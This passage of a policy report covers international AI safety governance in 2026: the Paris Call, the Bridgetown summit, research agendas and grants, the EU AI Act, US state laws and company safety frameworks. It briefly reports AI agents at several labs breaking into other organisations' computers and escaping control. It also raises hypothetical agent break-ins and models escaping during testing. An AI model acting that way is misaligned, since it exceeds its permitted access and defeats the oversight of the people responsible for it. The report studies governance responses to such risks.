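Gill made a related argument for the framework that Guterres was about to propose in Bridgetown. Global Issues quotes him as saying that it is "not a treaty" and "not regulation", and that countries could use it to build national systems for AI safety. A small country could copy a tested set of rules into its own law without waiting for every other government to agree.

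These arguments justify a voluntary start but do not explain why the Paris Call has no way to track progress. Without making anything legally binding, the signatories could have set a date for the repository to open, or agreed to report after a year on which promises they had kept. UNESCO's members must at least report on what they have done with a recommendation. CeSIA's criticism is therefore fair, even if binding rules were out of reach in November.

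In his message to Bridgetown, Macron argued that developers should have to agree to the Call's principles to get access to markets. The scientists at the Beijing dialogue had proposed a similar condition in 2024, but based it on an audit of the rules in a developer's home country. Macron's version would be easier to apply, because a government could just check for a signature, but also easier to satisfy, unless someone checked what the company did after signing.

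### Bridgetown and the request for a framework within a year

The United Nations and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, which had a wider range of participants than the Paris meeting. 谭 reports that they came from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. A senior US diplomat and Chinese experts were expected to take part. The organisers had not planned a negotiated text and kept military uses of AI off the programme, though Guterres used a public conversation at the summit to repeat his call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

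The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. At the close of the summit, he also phrased the request more modestly, as a call to "begin discussions", which governments could satisfy with a single meeting.

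A year is little time to agree on a framework. UNESCO's members took two years to agree on a recommendation they had already decided would be non-binding, and the new framework is supposed to include oversight, which is harder to agree on than principles. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and governments had not chosen his successor at the time of the summit. The second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for New York in May 2027 according to United Nations in India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, will come about halfway through that year. It would be a convenient place to discuss a draft, but its co-chairs only summarise the debate and cannot adopt a framework.

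If the framework is not regulation, as Gill's description suggests, an overseer could examine a developer's claims and publish its opinion, but could not order the company to change anything. That opinion might still influence a government deciding whether to buy a model. The overseer would need access to the model, though, and most of the leading developers are in two countries that have signed neither of the autumn's earlier texts.

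### Testing capacity and shared computing

Poorer countries complained instead that they could not check the AI systems they bought from abroad. Gill said that many lack the capacity to test such models or to prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, he said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. By the World Bank's classification, there are more than three times as many high-income countries as low-income ones, but high-income countries still have more than 20 times as many teams per country.

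Guterres wanted every country to be able to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. According to the United Nations, he had argued in Geneva in July that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align their tests, measures of risk and rules on responsibility. That is true of some faults but not all. The institutes' joint exercises found that safeguards often worked less well in other languages than in English, so a model that passes a shared test in English may still need a separate test in Khmer.

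Xinhua reported that participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would use these pools to give countries a basic level of computing power. In the Bridgetown Call to Action, participants urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for this purpose.

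GPUs would help a university that wanted to run and modify open-weight models. They matter less for testing a commercial model, because the developer runs it on its own computers and the tester mainly needs permission, good questions and people to grade the answers. Kenya's institute contributed fraud tasks and Kiswahili grading to the international network's tests, and a country with few chips could do similar work. Unless donors set aside money for testing, a regional pool could mostly serve other uses of AI, which may be valuable but would not make AI systems safer.

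Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley asked for more control as well as more capacity. According to allAfrica, she agreed with an interviewer that an AI company should be liable when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that Barbados should have a "kill switch" to block the company's models in an emergency. She wanted buyers to have the right to stop using a model as a condition of purchase.

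Her proposal complements the developers' pledge from Paris, under which the developer keeps control of the shutdown mechanism. A national switch would help if a model that a Barbadian hospital or ministry relied on began to behave dangerously, but not if an agent attacked the bank from a computer in another country. In that case Barbados would still depend on the developer's willingness to act, or on foreign courts for compensation.

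### Who is to do the research

Most of these declarations are about policy, but each contains a few tasks for researchers and testers.

| Text | Task | Who is to carry it out | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Continue research on frontier AI safety | Participating countries | Subjects and money |
| Seoul annex | Cooperate on AI safety science | Signatory governments, later through their institutes | Access to unreleased models |
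| Call for Control | Test models before deployment | Companies and qualified independent evaluators | Who approves the evaluators |
| Call for Control | Give all regions access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation | Governments and regional organisations | Who pays |
| Paris Call | Develop common standards, tools and methods for evaluation | Policymakers, researchers and developers together | Who leads, and by when |
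| Paris Call | Monitor new capabilities and attack their own models to find weaknesses | Developers | How much they must publish |
| Bridgetown summit | Build local testing capacity and shared computing | Governments, companies and foundations | Amounts and priorities |

Nearly all the tasks are about evaluation, which makes sense because leaders want to know how dangerous a model is before they decide what to do about it. But evaluation is only part of the research the Singapore Consensus covers. Nobody in the three autumn texts takes on finding safeguards that survive retraining, or training methods that make models less likely to adopt unwanted goals. The leaders call for AI that stays under human control, but most of the tasks they assign would only help people find out whether it does.

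The assignments are also vague about who is responsible. In Seoul, governments could give the work to institutes with staff and budgets, and the first joint test followed within six months. The Paris signatories assigned the common framework to policymakers, researchers and developers collectively, so no single group is accountable if nothing happens. Putting the institutes' network in charge would solve this, but the signatories only recognised the role that it "can play".

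### Who signs and who stays out

Five countries are both among the first supporters of the Call for Control and on the earliest list for the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. None of them is home to the largest frontier developers. Britain, France and Japan did not support the Call for Control at its launch but signed in Paris. The Paris text is softer on the points that could burden governments most, since it does not call for mandatory testing before deployment or suggest a new international institution. That may have made it easier to sign, though France may also have signed because it was the host.

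The US government's position has been fairly consistent in 2026. It signed a general declaration in New Delhi and sent Bessent to the Paris discussions, but did not sign the more specific text they produced. In September, President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to The Express Tribune. Jamaica Gleaner's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that founders of AI companies in San Francisco were delighted in October by the White House's view that the government should not regulate AI. Washington thus seems willing to discuss safety and accept promises from companies, but not to join other governments in setting requirements for them.

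The companies are divided too. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower AI development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed in Paris, and Meta did not. SpaceX is also missing from both early lists, so a company's view on the pace of development does not fully predict whether it will sign. Google and Meta have made no promise in Paris to disclose their models' weaknesses. Signatories that disclose theirs therefore take a commercial risk, which gives them a reason to interpret their commitments narrowly.

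Some governments have continued the work in smaller groups. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed in a joint statement to deepen cooperation on computing, defence, AI security and international governance (UK Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs the Nordic and Baltic countries' digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). In Bridgetown, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper.

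None of these groups includes the United States or China. The G20, where Burnham hopes to broker his agreement, includes both. It usually works by consensus, so an agreement would normally need both governments' support, which would let either one weaken the text.

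## Whether shared agendas change what is researched and funded

None of the texts described so far requires the governments and companies that sign it to fund new research. A shared agenda can still change research if a funder copies its topics into a call for proposals, or if a doctoral student picks a problem because respected researchers listed it. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because safety research was already growing fast when most of these meetings took place.

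### How the convenings compare

| Convening | Who can take part | How they agree | What they say about research | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | All member states | Negotiation, then a vote of the General Conference | Broad themes | Members report to UNESCO |
| IASEAI conferences | People who apply or register | Organisers issue a call to action | General requests | Yearly conference |
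| International Dialogues | Invited scientists | Signatures on a short statement | Red lines and, at first, a share of budgets | Next dialogue |
| Singapore Consensus | Invited experts and officials | Rounds of comments on a draft | About 20 topics, mostly unranked | New edition in 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts, with advisers whom governments nominate | The chair and writers decide | Gaps in the evidence | New editions and updates |
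| UN scientific panel | 40 people from an open call | Broad consensus of members | Seven gaps in the evidence | Yearly report to the Global Dialogue |
| Institutes' network | Nine countries and the EU, on joining | Shared test protocols | Exact prompts and scoring rules | More tests and guidance |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies that sign | Signature | Tasks in evaluation | None agreed |

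Bodies with many members mostly agree on general wording. UNESCO's 193 member states supported a Recommendation that lists no research problems, while the institutes' network, with ten founding members, could agree on individual prompts. Government delegates have interests to protect in many subjects, so vague wording is often the only wording that nobody opposes.

The UN's scientific panel partly avoids this trade-off because it recruited widely but its members speak only for themselves. ITU, the UN's digital office and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before the members were appointed, Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. UNESCO therefore had some influence over who writes the UN's assessment.

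Follow-up usually means another meeting or another edition. None of these procedures checks whether funders moved money towards the listed problems. Some reporting exists elsewhere. Mathias Cormann of the OECD told the New Delhi session that Digital Watch recorded that 25 organisations in nine countries had reported by February 2026 under the Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7's voluntary code for AI developers. Those reports are the organisations' own accounts. After the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, promised in *Building Momentum* to track what governments had agreed at each AI summit and how far they had carried it out. This suggests that the summits don't keep such a record themselves.

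### Eight people, 25 positions

Some of the same scientists help lead more than one of these bodies. The 2026 Singapore text by Bengio and colleagues lists 14 steering committee members, and the Safety Report, also by Bengio and colleagues, lists a chair and 24 senior advisers. The UN's *Panel Members* lists 40 people. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists 17 positions on the association's board and steering committee. With the four founders of the International Dialogues, that makes 100 positions. They are held by 83 people, eight of whom hold more than one.

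| Person | Singapore committee | Safety Report | UN panel | IASEAI | International Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Member | Chair | Co-chair | Steering committee | Founder |
| Stuart Russell | Member | Senior adviser | – | Board | Founder |
| Andrew Yao | Member | Senior adviser | – | Steering committee | Founder |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Member | Senior adviser | – | Steering committee | Founder |
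| Max Tegmark | Member | – | – | Steering committee | – |
| Alondra Nelson | – | Senior adviser | – | Steering committee | – |
| Teresa Ludermir | – | Senior adviser | Member | – | – |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | – | Senior adviser | Member | – | – |

The first four people in the table hold 17 of the 100 positions. A wider count would show more overlap. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, is a senior adviser to the Safety Report and signed the Beijing and Venice statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Three of the seven people who coordinated the writing of the 2026 Singapore text also worked on the Safety Report.

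The UN panel is the most separate of the five, since 37 of its members hold no other position in the count. But one of the 37, Leslie Teo, contributed to the 2026 Singapore text, and another, Balaraman Ravindran, was India's nominee to advise the *International AI Safety Report* in July 2025.

Overlapping membership matters because agreement among several bodies seems more convincing than the view of one. Suppose a panel endorses a research priority 80 per cent of the time when it is good and 40 per cent when it is not. One endorsement then doubles the odds that the priority is good. Starting from even odds, endorsements from four panels that judge independently raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If the same people sit on all four panels and always vote the same way, the last three endorsements add nothing, and the odds stay at 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

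The real bodies are somewhere between these extremes, and counting names can't show exactly where. The important question is whether the groups would make the same mistakes. Russell and Yao work in rival countries, so loyalty to one government cannot explain why they agree. But they may still share assumptions, because both chose to help found a series of meetings on extreme risks. The Singapore drafters also took many of their topics from the Safety Report, so a topic's appearance in both documents does not count as two independent judgments that it matters.

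### Grants since 2025

The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute leads, is the clearest case of new public money. It funds research on alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the fund at over £15 million on 30 July 2025. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. That is an average of roughly £450,000 each. The 16 backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, charities, and companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total.

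*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) may have helped to bring this about. The launch came 12 weeks after Singapore published the text. Its influence could have come through its listed contributors, who include people from at least six of the 16 backers: the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

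The UK government gave domestic reasons for the project, saying that solving alignment would remove a barrier to AI adoption and maintain Britain's competitive edge. The project's main page mentions no conference or shared agenda. The UK AI Security Institute does describe the project's support as reflecting "a growing global consensus", but this could equally refer to general opinion or to a document. The institute may also have influenced the Singapore document, because the drafters had used the institute's priorities as one of their sources.

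Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which about one in 13 succeeded. Unless most of the rejected proposals were poor, researchers lacked money more than ideas, and another list of topics would not have helped them much. One successful project Griffin cites is at LawZero, which Bengio co-leads. There is no evidence that he influenced the award, and such links are hard to avoid in a small field, but they are still a reason for funders to use reviewers who did not help write the agenda.

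Funding may not continue at this rate. Capacity expected a second round later in 2026, but the project's page now says the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

A smaller British programme has a documented link to the Seoul summit, where the UK AI Security Institute first announced it. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* later announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks. But Britain co-hosted the summit, and hosts like to have something to announce, so the government might have funded the same research anyway.

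AI Singapore, a national research programme, offered up to S$1.2 million per project over three years through its *AI Research-Governance* grants. In joint proposals, a quarter of the money was for experts in the social sciences, humanities and arts. AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the Singapore conference, so the Consensus cannot have caused it. The Consensus could have influenced the proposals, which researchers submitted between 22 May and 22 July.

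In January 2026 Singapore committed a much larger sum, over S$1 billion, to public AI research, according to the digital ministry's release *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in national AI research and development plan* (MDDI, 2026). The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) lists responsible AI among the priorities. But the plan also covers resource-efficient systems, researcher training, and help for industries that adopt AI, so the total is a poor measure of spending on safety.

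Private funders were also paying for safety research before the first Singapore text appeared. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a funding call by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, that closed in April 2025. Open Philanthropy wanted to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, about as much as the Alignment Project's first round.

To separate an agenda's effect from the general rise in funding, one could compare funding for the topics it lists with funding for similar unlisted topics. Suppose yearly grants for each group start at £20 million, then rise after publication to £30 million for listed topics and £28 million for unlisted ones. Listed topics would probably have gained £8 million anyway, so the agenda's estimated effect is the remaining £2 million. Even that may be an overestimate, because drafters tend to list topics that are already becoming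 popular.

The 2026 Singapore edition allows such a comparison because it promoted societal resilience and dropped the separate entries for corrigibility and measurement science. If funders follow the agenda, grants for resilience should grow relative to grants for the other two from 2027. Calls for proposals that cite the agenda would be more direct evidence.

### Papers, topics and co-authors

Counts of papers show what researchers worked on, though the results depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose nearly thirteenfold, from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026), which covers several of the same conferences, puts the share at about 9 per cent in 2022 and 12 per cent in 2025, an increase of a third.

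*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, covers a much larger body of literature. ETO found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research even under a very broad definition of safety. Output grew by 312 per cent over that period, with an especially large jump in 2023. Governments held their first AI summit only in November of that year, so it can explain little of the jump. The release of ChatGPT a year earlier is a likelier cause.

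Silva's figures end too early to show an effect of the Singapore Consensus, which appeared in May 2025. Researchers usually submit a paper months before the conference and start the work well before that, so the text can have influenced few papers from that year.

Counts for single topics will be more useful than totals. *Brainrot* found only 10 papers among 18,000 in 2025 on threats to cognitive and mental health, such as addiction and loss of skills. The 2026 Singapore text includes mental health, and a rise from so few papers would be easy to see. That rise would not prove that the agenda caused it, because news of chatbots harming vulnerable users could also lead researchers to the subject.

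An agenda can also reinforce a narrow view of a field. Silva argues that safety research has come to mean work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that it leaves out racism that AI systems already cause. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva's method partly explains this, since it gave each paper one main class and defined discrimination as a matter of ethics. But only 3 of the 254 papers about race described racial harm in safety terms, and Silva's classification did not affect how those papers were worded. Conferences that define safety by extreme risks may help to keep research on safety separate from research on race.

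Safety research is concentrated in a few countries. ETO found that 30 per cent of safety articles had American authors, 18 per cent had European authors and 12 per cent had Chinese authors. Of the most cited tenth of articles, 44 per cent had American authors. These figures omit articles published only in Chinese, so they understate China's share.

If the conferences bring researchers from different countries together, joint papers should become more common. The available baselines cover AI in general, and they differ. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that papers with authors from more than one country peaked at 36 per cent of AI research between 2015 and 2019. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which draws on nearly 500,000 papers, puts the share at almost 50 per cent in 2020. The two studies' choice of journals and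 conferences probably explains much of the gap.

The results also depend on how international collaboration is counted. By one measure, a paper by nine researchers in China and one in Britain is fully international. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* also uses a measure based on pairs of authors. The ten authors form 45 pairs, of which only nine cross a border, so by this measure the paper is 20 per cent international. A conference that led many papers to include one foreign author each would score well on the first measure but poorly on the second.

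*The AI research space* reports that US papers increasingly have Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors has fallen slightly since 2017. Both can happen if the number of joint papers grows faster than American output but more slowly than Chinese output. For example, if joint papers rise from 100 to 150 while American output rises from 1,000 to 1,200 and Chinese output from 500 to 1,000, the joint share rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent of American papers but falls from 20 to 15 per cent of Chinese papers. To find out whether the Chinese-Western dialogues lead to joint work, researchers should therefore count joint safety papers directly and check whether attendees write more of them than similar researchers who did not attend.

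### What specialists ranked first

The Singapore Consensus mostly avoids ranking its topics, but a survey from the same spring ranks research areas by priority. O'Brien and colleagues, several of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas in AI reliability and security. Only 53 replied, about one in ten. They answered between December 2024 and early March 2025 and rated the areas they knew.

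Respondents gave each area two scores from 1 to 5. Importance measured whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, which the survey defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability measured whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring clear progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages, so an area needed to do well on both. These were the top five:

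| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Place in the 2026 Singapore text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | Within risk analysis and prediction |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | Biological and chemical tests in the note for officials |
| Tests for deception, scheming and related behaviour | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | One of three main priorities |
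| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | Control section and companion report |
| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | Part of a main priority |

The priorities set in Singapore closely match the survey's 15 most promising areas, especially on evaluation. The main exception is the safety of open-weight models, a headline priority in Singapore that has no entry of its own on the survey's list. Societal resilience is also missing, but only because the survey was limited to technical work on or around the model.

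The specialists answered the survey before the first Singapore conference, so the conference's text cannot have shaped their views. The text probably recorded what many researchers already believed. If so, it would be useful to a funder from outside the field but would have changed little for researchers. The survey isn't fully independent confirmation of the text, because its list of areas and the text drew on some of the same literature reviews.

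The exact order is not very reliable. Only three people rated the importance of forecasting new abilities, which ranked first, and all gave it the maximum. If one of them had given it a 4, its product would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have ranked third. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, and they describe their results as directional. The sixth-placed area, finding hidden abilities in models, has 16 ratings, so its score is more reliable.

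The survey is more informative about what a given sum can buy. Respondents rated access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Their ratings for protecting a model's weights from theft showed a similar gap. Such work probably needs larger and longer programmes, so grants of up to £1 million, like those of the Alignment Project, suit it badly. If O'Brien and colleagues repeated the survey, they could see whether opinions had moved towards the topics that the 2026 Singapore text added, but they would need spending figures to see whether funding had moved too.

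### Too many forums, or a useful number?

Between February and November 2026, officials and scientists held at least nine international meetings on AI safety or ethics, from the New Delhi summit to the one in Bridgetown. Some were by invitation only, but a government that wanted to follow them all would have needed staff to read each text and compare its terms with the last. A large ministry can do this, but one with a single AI specialist has to choose, and may spend the year on declarations instead of testing the systems its hospitals buy.

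Membership lists support the complaint that poorer countries are left out. All 14 members of the Singapore steering committee work for organisations from Canada, China, Singapore or the United States. Everyone on IASEAI's steering committee works for an American, Canadian or Chinese organisation. Researchers in 42 countries applied to the Alignment Project, and the winning projects are in eight countries. *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds the Global South largely underrepresented in the co-author network of AI bias research, with 389 papers that have American authors and 25 that have Indian ones. The Partnership on AI warns that countries without their own infrastructure risk becoming "passive recipients" of AI.

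The UN panel does better, with eight of its 40 members coming from African countries, though four of the eight hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, according to the UN's short biographies. Those four may know their home countries' problems well, but a panel can be diverse by nationality and still draw much of its expertise from rich institutions.

One argument for having several forums is that no single one reaches everyone. The United States is leaving UNESCO, opposed the UN panel, and no longer has a nominee among the Safety Report's advisers, though it had one in July 2025. It remains in the institutes' network. China is outside that network but takes part in the Safety Report and the Singapore meetings. Closing any of these forums to improve efficiency could cut off a government that takes part in few others.

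Regional groups can also handle problems that global meetings neglect. Malaysia used its chairmanship of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025 to establish an AI safety network for the region. Malaysian minister Gobind Singh Deo told the New Delhi session that such work needed institutions so that it would outlast the governments that began it. He named online fraud, scams and deepfakes as immediate risks.

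Having several forums also protects against the failure of one. If each of three forums has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing within five years, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is under 3 per cent. If all three depend on the same funder or the same few scientists, it could be close to 30 per cent. The overlap in leadership therefore weakens this argument too, since both international assessments would need a new chair if Bengio left.

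The case for having several forums is stronger when they do different work. A test network and a scientific assessment can't easily replace each other. But leaders called for better evaluations in three separate texts within nine weeks, and those texts could probably have been combined. Merging forums wouldn't be enough to bring in poorer countries, because a single large meeting can also be expensive to attend and dominated by a few delegations. Travel money, remote participation and seats on the drafting committees would help those countries more directly, however many meetings there are.

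## How conference outputs compare with laws and company safety policies

A developer that ignores the Singapore Consensus or declines to sign the Paris Call breaks no rule. Laws and companies' own safety policies affect its work more directly. Both were in place in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, so those incidents are a practical test of both.

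### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules depend on how much computation was used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two levels. Developers of models trained with at least 10^23 FLOPs must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10^25 FLOPs, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure it against attack. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, can move a model below that threshold to the higher level if it poses a systemic risk.

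The Act words these duties broadly. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. Signatories must have outside experts evaluate a model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. Companies objected that even this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

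Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

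Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. Those rules will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on frontier models more than a year before its rules on many of the uses that concerned UNESCO's members in 2021.

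The AI Office may have too few people for the work. Agence Europe reported in 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety, and Fortune reported in July 2026 that 38 more people would join to monitor AI companies. The think tank Pour Demain recommends 160 supervisors by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even if all 38 new staff work on safety, the total would be 78, about half that number.

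### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and release a report on each new frontier model, according to Brookings. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

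The law sets no standards for these disclosures. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer whose framework commits it to testing every model for biological risks could be sued for skipping a test, while one whose framework mentions only "appropriate testing" would be much harder to sue.

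California also has no systematic way of checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This was a fair prediction. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

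New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, initially differed substantially from SB 53, but a March 2026 amendment brought it closely into line, according to IAPP. It takes effect in January 2027. The act lets New York's regulator write detailed rules and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state before operating a frontier model there. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits, also from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

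The European rules cover more models than the American ones. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which listed three models above 10^26 FLOPs and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. About 18 of the listed models fell in the EU's higher level, while California's threshold covered at most three. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the true numbers are probably higher. The EU also requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

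California may soon tighten its AI safety rules. In November 2026 a state report, prepared with advice from four outside experts, recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report also recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

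### Washington and Beijing

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the Trump administration has tried to limit state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them.

The administration became more cautious in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, officials briefly considered government review of such models before release, but the order they issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme. But that same month, the government used export controls to bar people without US citizenship from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. So the administration is willing to issue binding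 orders about particular models when it sees a threat to national security, even though it opposes general duties for developers.

A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives, also from June, would combine both positions by adopting much of the structure of the state laws and blocking states from regulating AI development for three years.

China regulates AI through several narrower rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services they offer the public could influence opinion. The Interim Measures exempt research that is not offered to the public, so they would not cover a model that escaped during internal testing, though China's general cybersecurity laws might.

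### Company safety policies

Company policies describe the abilities that make a model too dangerous to handle normally, which the laws mostly do not. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three cover abilities such as helping to make biological weapons or attacking computer networks.

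The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026), although no law required it to.

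Each company decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. In the 2025 versions of their safety policies, Anthropic left the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, OpenAI to its leadership with advice from an internal safety group, and Google DeepMind to its own review councils. These people know the models well, but they work for the company that would lose money from a delay.

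The companies can also rewrite their policies whenever they like. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had revised its policy three times, Google DeepMind twice and OpenAI once. Some revision is necessary, because the companies could not anticipate every danger when they wrote the early versions. But OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one careless competitor could lower standards elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, warned in 2026 that many of them were quietly weakening their safety commitments, according to KQED. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI, by contrast, was rewriting its rules because its agents had escaped.

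### The Seoul commitments as a bridge

Many companies have safety policies partly because of a summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Governments organized the summits, but each company chose its own thresholds. CSIS thinks the text was probably negotiated with the companies in the weeks before the Seoul summit, which would explain why it requires so little.

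Outside groups have since graded the companies in different ways, and CSIS summarises three of the results.

| Assessment | What it grades | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | How well companies keep their Seoul promises | Letters | Anthropic B–, other leading developers C or worse |
| SaferAI's ratings | Quality of risk management at companies with published frameworks | Percentages | Best company 34 per cent |
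| AI Safety Index 2025 | Safety and security measures in general | Letters, which outside reviewers award in six areas | 3 of 7 companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks |

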